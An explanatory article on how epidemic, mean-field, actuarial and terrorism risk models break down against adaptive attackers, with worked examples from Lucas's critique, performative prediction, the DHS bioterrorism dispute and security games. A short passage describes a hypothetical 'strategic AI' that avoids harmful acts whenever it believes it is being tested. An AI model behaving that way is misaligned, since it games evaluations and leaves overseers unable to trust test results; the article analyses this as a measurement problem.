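# When population-level risk models fail against adaptive adversaries and strategic AI

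## What population-level risk models are and what they hold constant

A population-level risk model predicts totals or shares in a large group from average rates, without tracking individual members. Epidemiologists use such models to forecast how many people a disease will infect, and insurers use them to forecast the cost of a year's claims. Around 1760, Daniel Bernoulli built a mathematical model of smallpox to argue for inoculation, and the equations that most epidemiologists start from today go back to a 1927 paper by William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick. Researchers have since applied the same mathematics to computer worms, data breaches and, most recently, attacks on and by AI systems.

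Any such forecast assumes that some rate or probability, called a stationary parameter, stays the same between the period that supplied the data and the period being forecast. Bernoulli's calculation had no effect on smallpox. But a criminal group that learns which attacks a company can now detect may switch to other attacks, and an AI system may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. In both cases, measuring the parameter or acting on it can change it. How much this harms the forecast depends on which parameter the model holds fixed, and the compartmental, mean-field and actuarial models now used for AI threats fix different ones.

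### Compartmental models

A compartmental model divides a population into states and gives the rates of movement between them. In the SIR model the states are susceptible, infected and recovered. Write s, i and r for the share of the population in each state, β for the infection rate and γ for the recovery rate. Then

ds/dt = −βsi,  di/dt = βsi − γi,  dr/dt = γi

The term βsi is the flow of new infections: each infected member makes β potentially infectious contacts a day, and a share s of them reaches somebody still susceptible. The term γi is the flow of recoveries, and an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. Recovery in this model brings permanent immunity. Where it brings none, as with a computer that staff clean but do not patch, the SIS model fits better, because recovered members go straight back to being susceptible:

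di/dt = βsi − γi,  with s = 1 − i

At the start of an outbreak nearly everyone is susceptible, so one infected member causes an average of β new infections a day for 1/γ days. The product, R0 = β/γ, is the average number of new infections that member causes in total, called the basic reproduction number. Infection grows if R0 is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. In the SIS model with R0 above 1, the infected share i settles where new infections balance recoveries, at β(1 − i) = γ, which gives i = 1 − 1/R0.

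Suppose an infected office computer infects 0.5 others a day and staff take five days on average to clean it. The infection rate β is then 0.5, the cleaning rate γ is 0.2, and their ratio R0 is 2.5. If cleaned computers can be reinfected, as in the SIS model, 60% of computers carry the malware in the long run. If cleaning also immunises them, the SIR model applies. *On the Dynamics of Deterministic Epidemic Propagation over Networks* (Mei, Mohagheghi and colleagues, 2017) sets out SIR formulas that give a peak of about 23% infected at once and about 89% infected at some time before the outbreak ends. The results are sensitive to errors in the rates. Halving β cuts the long-run SIS share from 60% to 20%, and the outbreak dies out if β is below 0.2.

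In these equations, β and γ stay fixed while the number of susceptible members changes. As that number falls, each infected member causes fewer new cases, and in the SIR example infections start to fall once fewer than 40% of the computers are still susceptible. The infection rate β combines two quantities that *Recent Advances in Epidemic Modeling* (Forien, Pang and Pardoux, 2021) separates in its derivation: how often members meet, and the chance that a meeting passes the infection on. A worm's creator can raise β by scanning more machines or by finding a better exploit.

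In 1927, Kermack and McKendrick let infectiousness vary with the time since infection and treated constant rates as a special case, in one section of their paper. Forien and colleagues complain that almost everyone since has used only the special case. The general version is more realistic about disease, but it would not help much in modelling a worm's author, because it also fixes the curve of infectiousness in advance, whatever anyone does in response. Models of outbreaks among AI agents (programs in which a language model plans and carries out actions) also use constant rates. For example, *AgentWorm* (2026) uses an SIS model with a fixed chance of recovery per cycle.

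### Mean-field models

The term βsi is an approximation, because a real computer catches a worm only from the computers it exchanges data with. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact network version, in which a computer's infection rate is a constant τ times the number of its infected neighbours. Solving this version exactly requires tracking how infections on different computers are correlated, so the SIS model needs 2^N − 1 equations for N computers, or more than a million for twenty computers.

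A mean-field model avoids this by replacing the named neighbours with an average:

τ × (infected neighbours of this computer) → τ × k × i

Here k is the average number of connections per computer and i is the infected share of the whole population. Each member now responds to the population's average and not to particular others. The quantities held constant are k and τ, the same for every member, and their product is the β of the previous equations. The SIR and SIS equations are therefore mean-field models as well as compartmental ones. *Epidemic outbreaks in complex heterogeneous networks* makes the same identification: random mixing at a constant contact rate is a mean-field treatment. (In a mean-field game, a relative of these models, each member chooses its best action given what the whole population does.)

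Infected computers cluster, because a machine whose neighbour has the worm is more likely to have it too. Averaging discards that information. Averaging does the least harm when the members of the population are numerous and interchangeable.

These models treat individuals as interchangeable because one number, the average number of connections k, has to represent all of them. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) describes this approximation as treating each member of a compartment "similarly and indistinguishably from the others in that same compartment". If one file server connects to 500 machines and every other machine connects to three, k describes neither the server nor the other machines.

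Population size matters because infection is random. Forien and colleagues derive the SIR equations as the limit of random individual infections as the population size N grows without bound, with the randomness in the infected share shrinking in proportion to 1/√N. They use measles, which has an R0 of about 15, as an example. When births supply new susceptible people, measles persists forever in the deterministic equations, whatever the population size, but in the random version it soon dies out by chance unless the population is at least on the order of a few million. Before vaccination, measles was always present in the United Kingdom, while in Iceland it died out quickly and came back with infected visitors. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues point out that an R0 above 1 does not guarantee an epidemic, since by chance the first few cases may all recover before they infect anyone.

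Both conditions are often tolerable assumptions for office computers, but they are much harder to justify for attackers. A country may have millions of similar laptops and face only a handful of groups able to write a new exploit for them. If one of five groups changes its plans, the other four are too few to average out the change.

### Actuarial models

An actuarial model estimates future losses from the frequency and size of past ones. Its standard formula is

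S = Y1 + Y2 + … + YN

where S is the year's total loss, N is the random number of claims and each Y is the random size of one claim. In the textbook version the sizes are independent draws from a single distribution, and the number of claims has no bearing on how large they are. It then follows, in the notation where E is an average and Var a variance (the square of the standard deviation), that

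E[S] = E[N] × E[Y],  Var(S) = E[N] × Var(Y) + Var(N) × E[Y]²

The fixed quantities are the frequency of claims and the distribution of their sizes.

Pooling works because independent losses above and below expectations partly cancel out. Expected total claims from n similar firms grow in proportion to n, but their standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n, so the uncertainty per firm shrinks as the pool grows. An insurer can then charge each firm its expected loss plus a modest margin.

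Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with an independent 2% chance a year of a successful attack. The insurer expects 20 claims a year, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4, so most years will have between 11 and 29. If a claim costs $100,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $200,000, the expected total is $2 million, with a standard deviation of about $1 million. With 100,000 firms, the standard deviation of the claim count falls from 22% of the expected number to 2.2%.

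Now suppose an attacker finds a method that works against software every firm uses, and each firm's chance of a claim rises to 6%. About 60 claims arrive, some nine standard deviations above the forecast, which is nearly impossible under the original model. The total cost of the claims is only about four standard deviations above its forecast, because claims vary in size and that adds noise. A bigger pool makes the surprise worse, because pooling averages out individual luck but does not reduce a change that affects every member. With 100,000 firms, the insurer expects 2,000 claims and receives 6,000, a gap of 90 standard deviations.

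An insurer who sees the danger can include it in the model. If such a method turns up in one year out of ten, expected claims rise to 24, and the standard deviation jumps to about 13, or 54% of the expected number. Insuring 100,000 firms instead of 1,000 lowers that percentage only to 50%. Awiszus and colleagues treat shared causes, which they call systematic risk, the same way. They make the claim rate itself random, so that claims are independent only once the rate is known. This improves the model, but somebody still has to supply the "one year in ten" and the 6%, which are also fixed parameters. A shared cause is easy to picture for AI, since three providers of underlying models serve more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026).

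### Stationarity, independence and exchangeability

The example of the 1,000 firms also helps separate three assumptions that modellers tend to make together. Stationarity means that the probabilities don't change over time, so a probability of 2% this year is still 2% next year. Independence means that an attack on one firm carries no information about the others. Exchangeability means that swapping firms leaves every probability unchanged, so the chance that firms 3 and 17 are both attacked equals the chance that firms 500 and 801 are both attacked.

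The assumptions of stationarity, independence and exchangeability can fail separately. When the new method raises every firm's risk from 2% to 6%, stationarity fails but the firms are as exchangeable as before. If nobody knows whether the method is in circulation, independence fails too. Fifteen claims by the end of March, when the insurer expected five, are strong evidence of the higher rate, so a sixteenth becomes more likely. If the attacker starts targeting the firms with the most cash, exchangeability fails, and the 2% may still be right for the total even though it is wrong for nearly every firm.

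Testing depends just as much on exchangeability. An engineer who runs an AI system through 1,000 independent tests and sees no harmful act can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate of harmful acts is below about 0.3%. That figure applies to real use only if tests and real uses are exchangeable.

### Drift, selection and strategy

People who work with these models know that the rates change. Awiszus and colleagues call the landscape of cyber risk "highly non-stationary" and describe, among other tools, a claim rate that varies over time, which an insurer can re-estimate as data come in. Whether re-estimation is enough depends on why the rate is changing.

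Drift is a change in risk that has outside causes. For example, an industry might move its records to online storage over five years, raising the yearly chance of a breach from 2% to 3%. Re-estimating the rate more often corrects for drift if there is enough data, but small changes take a lot of data to detect. In the pool of 1,000 firms, a rise from 2% to 2.2% adds an average of two claims a year, while the standard deviation is 4.4. The insurer would need nearly 20 years of claims at the new rate for the difference to reach two standard deviations. With 100,000 firms, one year would be enough.

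Selection changes a population because successful variants spread. Suppose a sender of junk mail generates thousands of wordings and re-sends whichever ones draw replies. A filter that stopped 99% of the messages in January stops a much smaller share by March, even though the sender never studied it, because the sender keeps using the wordings it missed. Re-estimating the filter is only a partial remedy, because it works only while new data arrive faster than the variants spread, and each update determines which wordings survive next.

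Risk changes strategically when someone chooses how to respond to the defence. Suppose a bank reviews every transfer above $10,000. Thieves learn of the rule and send $9,500. The bank studies its recent losses and lowers the limit to $5,000, and the thieves send $4,800. Each of the bank's estimates is accurate for the rule it has just replaced. Re-estimating faster shortens the period of error after each change but doesn't solve the problem, because the bank needs to know its losses under a rule it has not yet introduced, and past data do not contain them. It needs to know how the attack rate depends on the defence, but the model provides only a single number or a curve over time. Thieves can also hold a method back until the stakes are high, and the bank has no data on that method until they use it.

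Sixty claims look the same in the accounts whichever of these causes produced them. The usual models do not help distinguish the causes. Awiszus and colleagues class epidemic models as mechanistic, meaning that they typically omit participants' rational or strategic behaviour, and leave choice to game theory.

The thieves are adaptive adversaries, meaning attackers who change their method, target or timing after learning about the defence. The distinction between selection and adaptation is not sharp, and a junk-mail sender moves from the first to the second by starting to test the filter with trial messages.

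A strategic AI is an AI system whose behaviour depends on what it believes about being tested, scored or monitored. "Believes" here means only that signs of a test change what the system does, and implies nothing about consciousness. If a system refrains from harmful acts whenever it believes it is being tested, the engineer's 0.3% describes only its behaviour in tests. Running 10,000 more tests of the same kind would tighten the bound on how often it acts harmfully in tests, without showing how often it does so elsewhere.

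## When a risk estimate changes the risk

The thieves who kept just under each of the bank's review limits illustrate a general argument, which has four steps:

1. A defender estimates how likely each kind of attack is, and uses the estimates to decide what to protect.
2. Attackers see the estimates, or see enough of the resulting defence to plan around it.
3. Attackers choose their method, target or timing partly on the basis of what they see.
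4. The true rate of attack therefore depends on the estimate, and an estimate is accurate only if it is still accurate once people have acted on it.

Here r is the estimate and f(r) is the true rate after people have acted on it. A model with a stationary parameter assumes that f is constant, so the true rate is the same whatever the estimate. If f is not constant, the estimate is accurate only where r = f(r).

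The fourth step follows from the other three, so the argument fails only where one of those three fails. An estimate that nobody uses does not change the risk. Attackers cannot plan around a defence they cannot observe, although thieves whose $12,000 transfers keep failing will roughly work out the limit without reading any document. An attacker with one method and one possible target has nothing to switch to. In these cases f is nearly flat and ordinary statistics work well. Hurricanes are the limiting case, because a forecast may change how many people are in the storm's path but not the path itself.

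### Lucas's critique of economic forecasting

Economists had this argument in the 1970s. Governments were comparing policies with large statistical models of the form

next year's economy = F(this year's economy, policy, θ, chance)

where θ stands for numbers estimated from past data, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To compare two policies, an economist put each of them into the formula and left θ alone. Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that θ summarises decisions people made under the old policy, and that they will decide differently under a new one. Hence "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

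Lucas's best-known example concerns inflation. Past data showed high output in years of high inflation, which seemed to offer governments a trade of one for the other. In Lucas's model, a firm sees the price of its own product rise but can't tell whether demand for that product has grown or all prices are going up. The firm's managers treat part of the rise as real demand and produce more. Output then follows

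output above trend = b × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose b is 0.5 and firms expect inflation of 2%. In years when inflation reaches 4%, output is 1% above trend, and an economist who plots output against inflation finds a reliable relationship. A government that aims for 4% every year gets the extra 1% only until firms expect 4%. Output then returns to trend, while inflation stays at 4%. The slope b can also change. If the general price level becomes harder to predict, firms attribute more of any price rise to inflation and raise output less in response.

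People's responses can also make a policy stronger than past data suggest. Lucas calculated that an investment tax credit might stimulate several times as much investment as a standard estimate implied.

Lucas praised the short-term record of the large econometric models and attributed it to the forecasters' habit of adjusting their equations whenever recent errors ran in one direction. Such re-estimation corrects for drift but not for the effects of an untried policy. It can fail even in the short term, because some policies change behaviour at once. Lucas's example is an income tax surcharge that the government announces as temporary.

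Lucas proposed replacing the fixed θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the policy rule, and estimating how behaviour depends on the rule. This requires data from periods with different rules. It also requires a public that understands the rule, since an outsider can't predict how people will respond to a policy they are guessing at. Lucas concluded that governments must explain their policies to citizens if they want to forecast how citizens will respond.

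A security team can hardly do the same with burglars. Secrecy makes a defence harder to exploit, but it also makes attackers' responses harder to forecast, because they act on guesses the defender cannot see. Lucas's firms and households were also adapting to changed circumstances rather than trying to defeat anybody, whereas an attacker profits directly from the defender's mistakes. Lucas credited the idea to Frank Knight, Milton Friedman and John Muth.

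### Performative prediction

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues gave the problem a general mathematical form called performative prediction, in which using a predictive model changes the data it is supposed to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work that followed. In one example, a navigation app sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road becomes slow. None of the drivers is trying to fool the app, and the survey uses the case to distinguish performative prediction from Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

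Suppose that using a model with parameters θ brings about a distribution of data D(θ). Write Risk(θ, D(θ′)) for the average error of model θ on the data that model θ′ brings about. Kehrenberg and colleagues then define two kinds of solution:

θ is stable if it minimises Risk(·, D(θ)), with the data held at D(θ)

θ is optimal if it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)), with the data allowed to change as θ does

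A stable model is the best fit to the data it causes, so retraining it on those data produces the same model. An optimal model has the lowest error of any model when each is tested on the data it causes. Finding an optimal model is usually much harder, since it requires knowing what data every other model would cause.

For an attack rate, θ is the single number r. If the engineer measures error by squared differences, the best fit to any data is the average rate in that data. Retraining therefore replaces r with f(r), and the stable point is where r = f(r).

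Suppose 10% of firms suffer an attack each year when the published estimate is zero. Each percentage point of published risk persuades some firms to buy protection and lowers the true rate by half a point:

f(r) = 0.10 − 0.5r

An analyst measures a rate of 10% and publishes it, and the rate falls to 5%. When the analyst publishes 5%, firms relax and the rate rises to 7.5%. The next figures are 6.25% and 6.9%, and the estimates settle at 0.10/1.5, or about 6.7%. Each round halves the remaining error and reverses its direction.

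Suppose that attackers and firms react three times as strongly, so that f(r) = 0.10 − 1.5r. A stable estimate still exists, at 4%, but retraining moves the analyst's estimate away from it. An analyst who starts close, at 5%, gets 2.5%, then 6.25%, 0.6% and 9.1%. The formula next gives a negative number, which in practice means no attacks. From then on, the rate alternates between 10% and zero. Each year the analyst publishes an accurate measurement of the previous year's rate, which differs from the new rate by 10 percentage points, the largest error possible in this model.

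Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for retraining to converge. Let ε be the most that the data can move for each unit of change in the model. (The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average shift that turns one into the other.) Let L be the most that the slope of the error can change for each unit of movement in the data, and let m be the least amount by which the error curve bends upward around its minimum. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

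ε < m/L

With squared error, m and L are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1. In the attack example, ε is the steepness of f, which was 0.5 in the stable case and 1.5 in the unstable one.

Adjusting the estimate gradually also helps. If the analyst in the unstable case moves only halfway from the old estimate to the new measurement, the sequence starting at 5% continues 3.75%, 4.06%, 3.98% and so on towards 4%. The wild swings come from replacing the old estimate entirely with each new measurement. But the analyst has to know roughly how steep f is to choose a safe step, and can't learn that from a single year of data.

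Retraining can converge on a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which it settles on the worst model available. A small example with the same structure is a company that follows up its staff's reports of suspicious emails. The weekly net benefit is the hours spent multiplied by the number of reports, minus half the square of the hours. Staff send 0.75 reports for every hour of follow-up, because they report more when somebody listens. With ten hours of follow-up, the company receives 7.5 reports. If it treats that number as fixed, its best choice is to cut follow-up to 7.5 hours. Staff then send about 5.6 reports, so the company cuts again, and the programme shrinks towards nothing. Staying at ten hours would have given a net benefit of 25 a week, compared with zero at zero hours.

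Accuracy may also be the wrong aim. Under f(r) = 0.10 − 0.5r, publishing an estimate of 20% reduces attacks to zero, so the most useful estimate is a false one. But once firms learned that the figures were inflated, they would stop buying protection in response and f would change, which is Lucas's objection again. An honest warning can also look wrong because people acted on it. Some American school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then help them, and every student who graduates because of the help counts as an error in the prediction. Likewise, if a company guards the server its analysts warned about and no attack comes, the company can't tell from the record alone whether the analysts were wrong or the protection worked.

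Two of the theory's assumptions fit attackers badly. The first is that behaviour changes smoothly with the model, which *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, identifies as the theory's main difference from approaches that start from what people want. Attackers who want the easiest target may all switch at once. Suppose they strike 10% of firms whenever the published risk is below 5% and stay away otherwise. No published estimate can then be accurate, because any estimate below 5% is too low and any estimate of 5% or more is too high. The second assumption, which Kehrenberg and colleagues note in the basic form of the theory, is that the world reacts to each model as though it were the first. But thieves who have learned to split a $12,000 transfer into two still know how to do so after the bank drops its limit.

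### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts argued over the same problem after the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applied probabilistic risk assessment to terrorism. Probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA, calculates risk by assigning probabilities to events and multiplying along chains of them. Its origins lie in the study of nuclear reactor accidents. For terrorism, analysts commonly use it in the form

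Risk = P(A) × P(S|A) × C

where P(A) is the probability of an attack (the threat), P(S|A) is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs (the vulnerability) and C is the loss if it succeeds (the consequence). An attack with a 1% chance of happening this year, a 30% chance of success and a cost of $50 million carries a risk of $150,000.

DHS's first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, finished in 2006, ranked 27 natural pathogens and one engineered strain of anthrax. Dozens of experts estimated the probabilities of terrorists' actions, such as choosing a particular pathogen, acquiring it and picking a particular target. Compartmental models supplied the casualties for infectious diseases. DHS then asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. In its 2008 draft report, the review committee advised against using the assessment for decisions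 until DHS had corrected it. The committee objected that the probability of a terrorist's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) also lists mathematical and statistical mistakes, and models more detailed than the data could support.

In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), five committee members, including Parnell and Borio, imagine experts using the method before September 11, 2001. The experts would have assigned a small probability to the World Trade Center as the target and another to aircraft as the weapon, and multiplying the two would have made the danger look negligible.

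The illustration is a little unfair to PRA. Any single scenario has a small probability, for earthquakes as much as for terrorism, and this isn't a problem if the scenarios add up correctly. The difficulty is in how the probability is distributed among them. Suppose 999 of 1,000 possible attacks would kill 100 people each and the other would kill a million. An attack kills about 1,100 people on average if attackers pick at random, but a million if they can find the worst option and want it.

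Much of the disagreement was about how well attackers can identify the most damaging option. In its reply to the draft, DHS (2008) objected that the committee's alternative models assumed that terrorists always know which choices do the most damage. The government's own models could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack, and DHS doubted that a terrorist group had anything as good. An analyst would need data on what the terrorists expect to happen, and nobody had it. DHS also said that its experts had considered terrorists' aims when they gave their probabilities, and that a simpler analysis had confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking. The same department produced both analyses, so their agreement doesn't test either against real attacks. DHS admitted to one of the mathematical mistakes but said it had no effect on the results.

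The fullest defence of PRA came two years later from a group that included Steven Bennett, the manager of the DHS assessment. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) argue that a probability is a degree of belief, and that an analyst can assign one to a terrorist attack as well as to a pipe failure. They see "no fundamental difference" between the two cases in how the probabilities depend on what the analyst knows. They say analysts should reassess the probabilities when the government adds a defence. For instance, countermeasures against shoulder-fired missiles may deter terrorists from using them against airliners.

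Ezell and colleagues also have a good argument for using numbers rather than words. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write it, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but the State Department took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, a disagreement that a stated probability would have exposed at once.

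Ezell and colleagues concede that it is nearly impossible to determine whether terrorists know about a particular defence and are adjusting to it. They suggest showing decision-makers the revised risks beside the original ones. Presenting both shows the uncertainty, but it leaves open which figure should guide spending.

### Objections to the formula

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, had already raised several objections that apply even if no one adapts to the risk estimate. One is that the three factors are correlated. Suppose a depot is guarded on half of all days. An attack would succeed 90% of the time on unguarded days and 10% of the time on guarded days. Attackers strike on 10% of unguarded days and never on guarded days. The average threat is 5% a day and the average vulnerability is 50%, so their product is 2.5%. But the true daily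 chance of a successful attack is 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.90, or 4.5%. Multiplying the average threat by the success rate of actual attacks, 90%, would give the right answer, but an engineer who inspected the depot on random days would measure vulnerability as 50%.

Cox also points out that risks calculated this way do not add up and can't be used to decide where a government should spend. If a city can manage with either of its two power lines, losing one does no harm, but losing both causes a blackout. A site with a risk of $10 million may be impossible to protect, while a $100,000 lock would halve the risk at a site scored at $4 million. Security games develop Cox's preferred alternative, a two-level calculation in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence for which that response is least bad.

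*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) considers attackers who can see the defender's risk estimates. Suppose experts rank five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who has seen the ranking avoids the top two, which the defender has probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which look too hard, and carries out the third. Such a ranking is self-defeating because, whatever order the experts choose, the attacks at the top have no chance of happening.

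A different attacker has no idea which attack will work and tries whichever one the experts rank as most likely to succeed. This makes the ranking self-fulfilling, and a random number generator's ranking would predict the attack just as well if the attacker followed it instead. In terms of r = f(r), every ranking is accurate about what this attacker does next, whereas no ranking was accurate for the first attacker. The experts might have produced the same ranking from the same evidence in both cases.

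An attacker's patience also affects P(S|A), the middle factor of the formula. Suppose the chance of success each day is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and the attacker can see each day's value. An attacker who waits for at least 50% strikes after two days on average and succeeds 75% of the time. One who waits for at least 90% strikes after ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. The building and guards are the same in both cases, so P(S|A) depends partly on the attacker.

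### The two-attack example

Brown and Cox's main example does not need an attacker who reads the estimate. An attacker can afford one of two attacks. Both sides believe that A has a 30% chance of success and B a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if there is no protection. The defender can guard one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or split the budget, which cuts them to 200,000 at either target. The protection limits deaths without affecting the chance of success, and the attacker cares only about success. (The paper swaps the letters A and B in a few places; the figures here follow its opening definitions.)

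A simple probabilistic risk assessment predicts attack B, which is more likely to succeed, and recommends guarding against it. That recommendation is right if the attacker learns nothing new. Guarding against B leaves 0.6 × 100,000 = 60,000 expected deaths, while splitting the budget leaves 0.6 × 200,000 = 120,000.

Now let the attacker research B beforehand and find out for certain whether it would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and then the attacker uses it. There is a 40% chance that it would not, and then the attacker tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The total chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 72%. Expected deaths are

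no protection: 0.72 × 1,000,000 = 720,000

guard B: 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.12 × 1,000,000 = 180,000

split: 0.72 × 200,000 = 144,000

Guarding B saves 540,000 expected lives and splitting saves 576,000. The experts' estimates of 30% and 60% are still correct given what they know. The recommendation fails because information that only the attacker will have creates a 40% chance of attack A.

Research matters only if it can change the attacker's choice. If it could only move B's chance of success to 40% or 80%, and A's to 25% or 35%, the attacker would always choose B, and guarding B would again be best. The attacker might also be able to research both attacks. If whether A would work is independent of whether B would, and the attacker prefers A when both would work, A happens with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The remaining probability, 0.28, is that the attacker does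 not attack.

In this last situation, the chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72%, but every attack succeeds. Expected deaths without protection are 720,000, compared with 600,000 when the attacker knows nothing extra. Brown and Cox describe this situation as the one with the lowest risk to the defender, which is true of the chance of an attack but not of expected deaths.

A defender who doesn't know which research is possible has no single set of probabilities to use. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation for this case. The defender lists the probabilities that could be true, finds each defence's worst expected loss across that list, and chooses the defence whose worst loss is smallest. Expected deaths in the three situations are as follows.

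| Defence | No research | B researched | Both researched | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
| Guard B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Splitting the budget is the best option. It is also best in the paper's simpler table, which lists the deaths from a successful attack but not the attack's probability. The worst case in that table is a million deaths if either target is guarded alone and 200,000 if the budget is split.

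If the attacker does no research, splitting, the robust choice, leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than guarding B. Which choice is robust also depends on how well split protection works. If splitting cut the deaths from a successful attack only to 500,000, its worst case would be 360,000 expected deaths, and guarding B would be the robust choice. Someone also has to decide which possibilities belong on the list. The method therefore replaces a guess about what the attacker will do with a guess about everything the attacker might be able to do, which is often easier to make.

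### Records that hide who attacked

Experts with plenty of data can make the same mistake. Brown and Cox describe a hypothetical record of 2,111 attacks by two kinds of attacker.

| Successful attacks | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

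The defender sees only the bottom row and strengthens the defences against A, which seems four times as dangerous as B. But both kinds of attacker succeed more often with B. Attack A has the higher overall success rate only because elite attackers mostly used it. If the new defences push everyone to B and each group's success rate with B stays the same, the share of attacks that succeed rises from 29% to 49%.

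The example shows that a table of past attacks can mislead, but it is less convincing as a forecast. The 91% comes from only eleven attempts. The elite attackers also chose A a thousand times although B worked better for them, so they must have had another reason, such as cost or the value of the target. The table does not record that reason, which might keep them from moving to B.

### Replies and comparisons

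Ezell replied in a letter to the journal that toy examples do not show that the critics' methods would work on real problems, and that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) responded in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim, and that analysts can't consider what terrorists know when the terrorists know more than the analysts do. Both of their answers are logically correct, but neither shows how often the formula misleads in practice, which a government department would want to know when choosing a method.

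They also disagreed over forecasting records. Ezell mentioned a US military system for predicting political crises, with targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of that system, which found that naive models came close to both targets using little more than a country's recent past and facts such as its population and terrain. A model that relies only on the recent past does well while a war or a period of peace continues, but it misses the start and end of each. A fixed attack rate can score well for the same reason, but it will score worst in the year an attacker changes plans.

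The two sides disagree less about the two-attack example than their tone suggests. Brown and Cox accept that an analyst can model the attacker's future information with a decision tree or a game tree, and Ezell and colleagues count both among their tools. An analyst who added a branch for the attacker's research would find that splitting the budget is better, and could reasonably call the calculation a PRA.

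*A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) compares the assumptions and results of event trees, Bayesian networks, decision trees, game theory and several combinations on one illustrative problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. Estimating the probability of each attacker decision directly proved to be a complex judgement for experts, mainly because the attacker adapts to what the defender does. The combined methods break that judgement into parts and show how the risk changes with each defence. Because the problem was invented, the comparison indicates which methods capture attackers' adaptation, but not which best predict real attacks. Official advice had also become less absolute by then. For the security of nuclear sites, the National Research Council (2011) recommended both risk assessment techniques and scenarios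 that take the adversary's perspective.

In the two-attack example, the defender can break up the judgement by asking experts for the probability q that the attacker can research B, instead of the probability of attack B. Expected deaths are then 60,000 + 120,000q if the defender guards B and 120,000 + 24,000q if the defender splits the budget. The two are equal at q = 62.5%, so the defender should guard B if q is lower and split the budget if it is higher. Experts may know more about an attacker's means of research than about the attacker's final choice, and they only need to judge whether q is above or below 62.5%. However, if the attacker can see which target is guarded and cares how many people die, the defender also has to model the attacker's choice.

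## Security games: modelling the attacker's choice

A security game replaces the probability of an attack with the attacker's decision. The analyst lists what the attacker would gain from each target, works out how each possible defence changes those gains, and finds which target the attacker would choose under each one. The threat becomes an output of the calculation, as the National Research Council's committee had wanted for bioterrorism.

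Most of this work uses a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before choosing. In a Stackelberg security game, the defender leads by committing to a random schedule, such as guarding a building on 70% of days. The attacker learns the odds by watching, but not where the guard will be on a given day. The attacker then chooses the target with the highest expected reward given those odds.

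Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, define the game with four numbers for each target: each side's payoff from an attack there when a guard covers it, and each side's payoff when no guard does. If the defender covers a target with probability c, the attacker's expected payoff from attacking it is

c × (payoff if covered) + (1 − c) × (payoff if uncovered)

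The defender's expected payoff has the same form. Covering a target must help the defender and hurt the attacker, but one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. In the standard solution, called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker picks the target with the highest expected payoff, and the defender picks the schedule that does best given that response. If several targets tie, the attacker is assumed to pick the one that is best for the defender. This assumption is mild because the defender can usually break the tie by slightly changing the odds that each target is covered.

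### One guard and two targets

Suppose an airport has a terminal, a car park and one guard. An attack on the guarded place always fails. The airport loses 10 if an attack on the terminal succeeds and 4 if an attack on the car park succeeds. The attacker gains whatever the airport loses, so the game is zero-sum.

In the past, 80% of attacks hit the terminal and 20% hit the car park. A defender who assumes this split will continue expects to lose 0.8 × 10 = 8 per attack if the terminal is unguarded and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 if the car park is unguarded, and so posts the guard at the terminal every day. An attacker who watches for a week attacks the car park instead, and the loss is 4, five times the forecast of 0.8.

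Now let the guard be at the terminal on a share c of days. An attack there gains 10(1 − c) on average, and an attack on the car park gains 4c. The attacker takes the larger of the two, so the defender does best by making them equal:

10(1 − c) = 4c, so c = 10/14, or about 71%

The expected loss is then 40/14, or about 2.86, wherever the attack comes.

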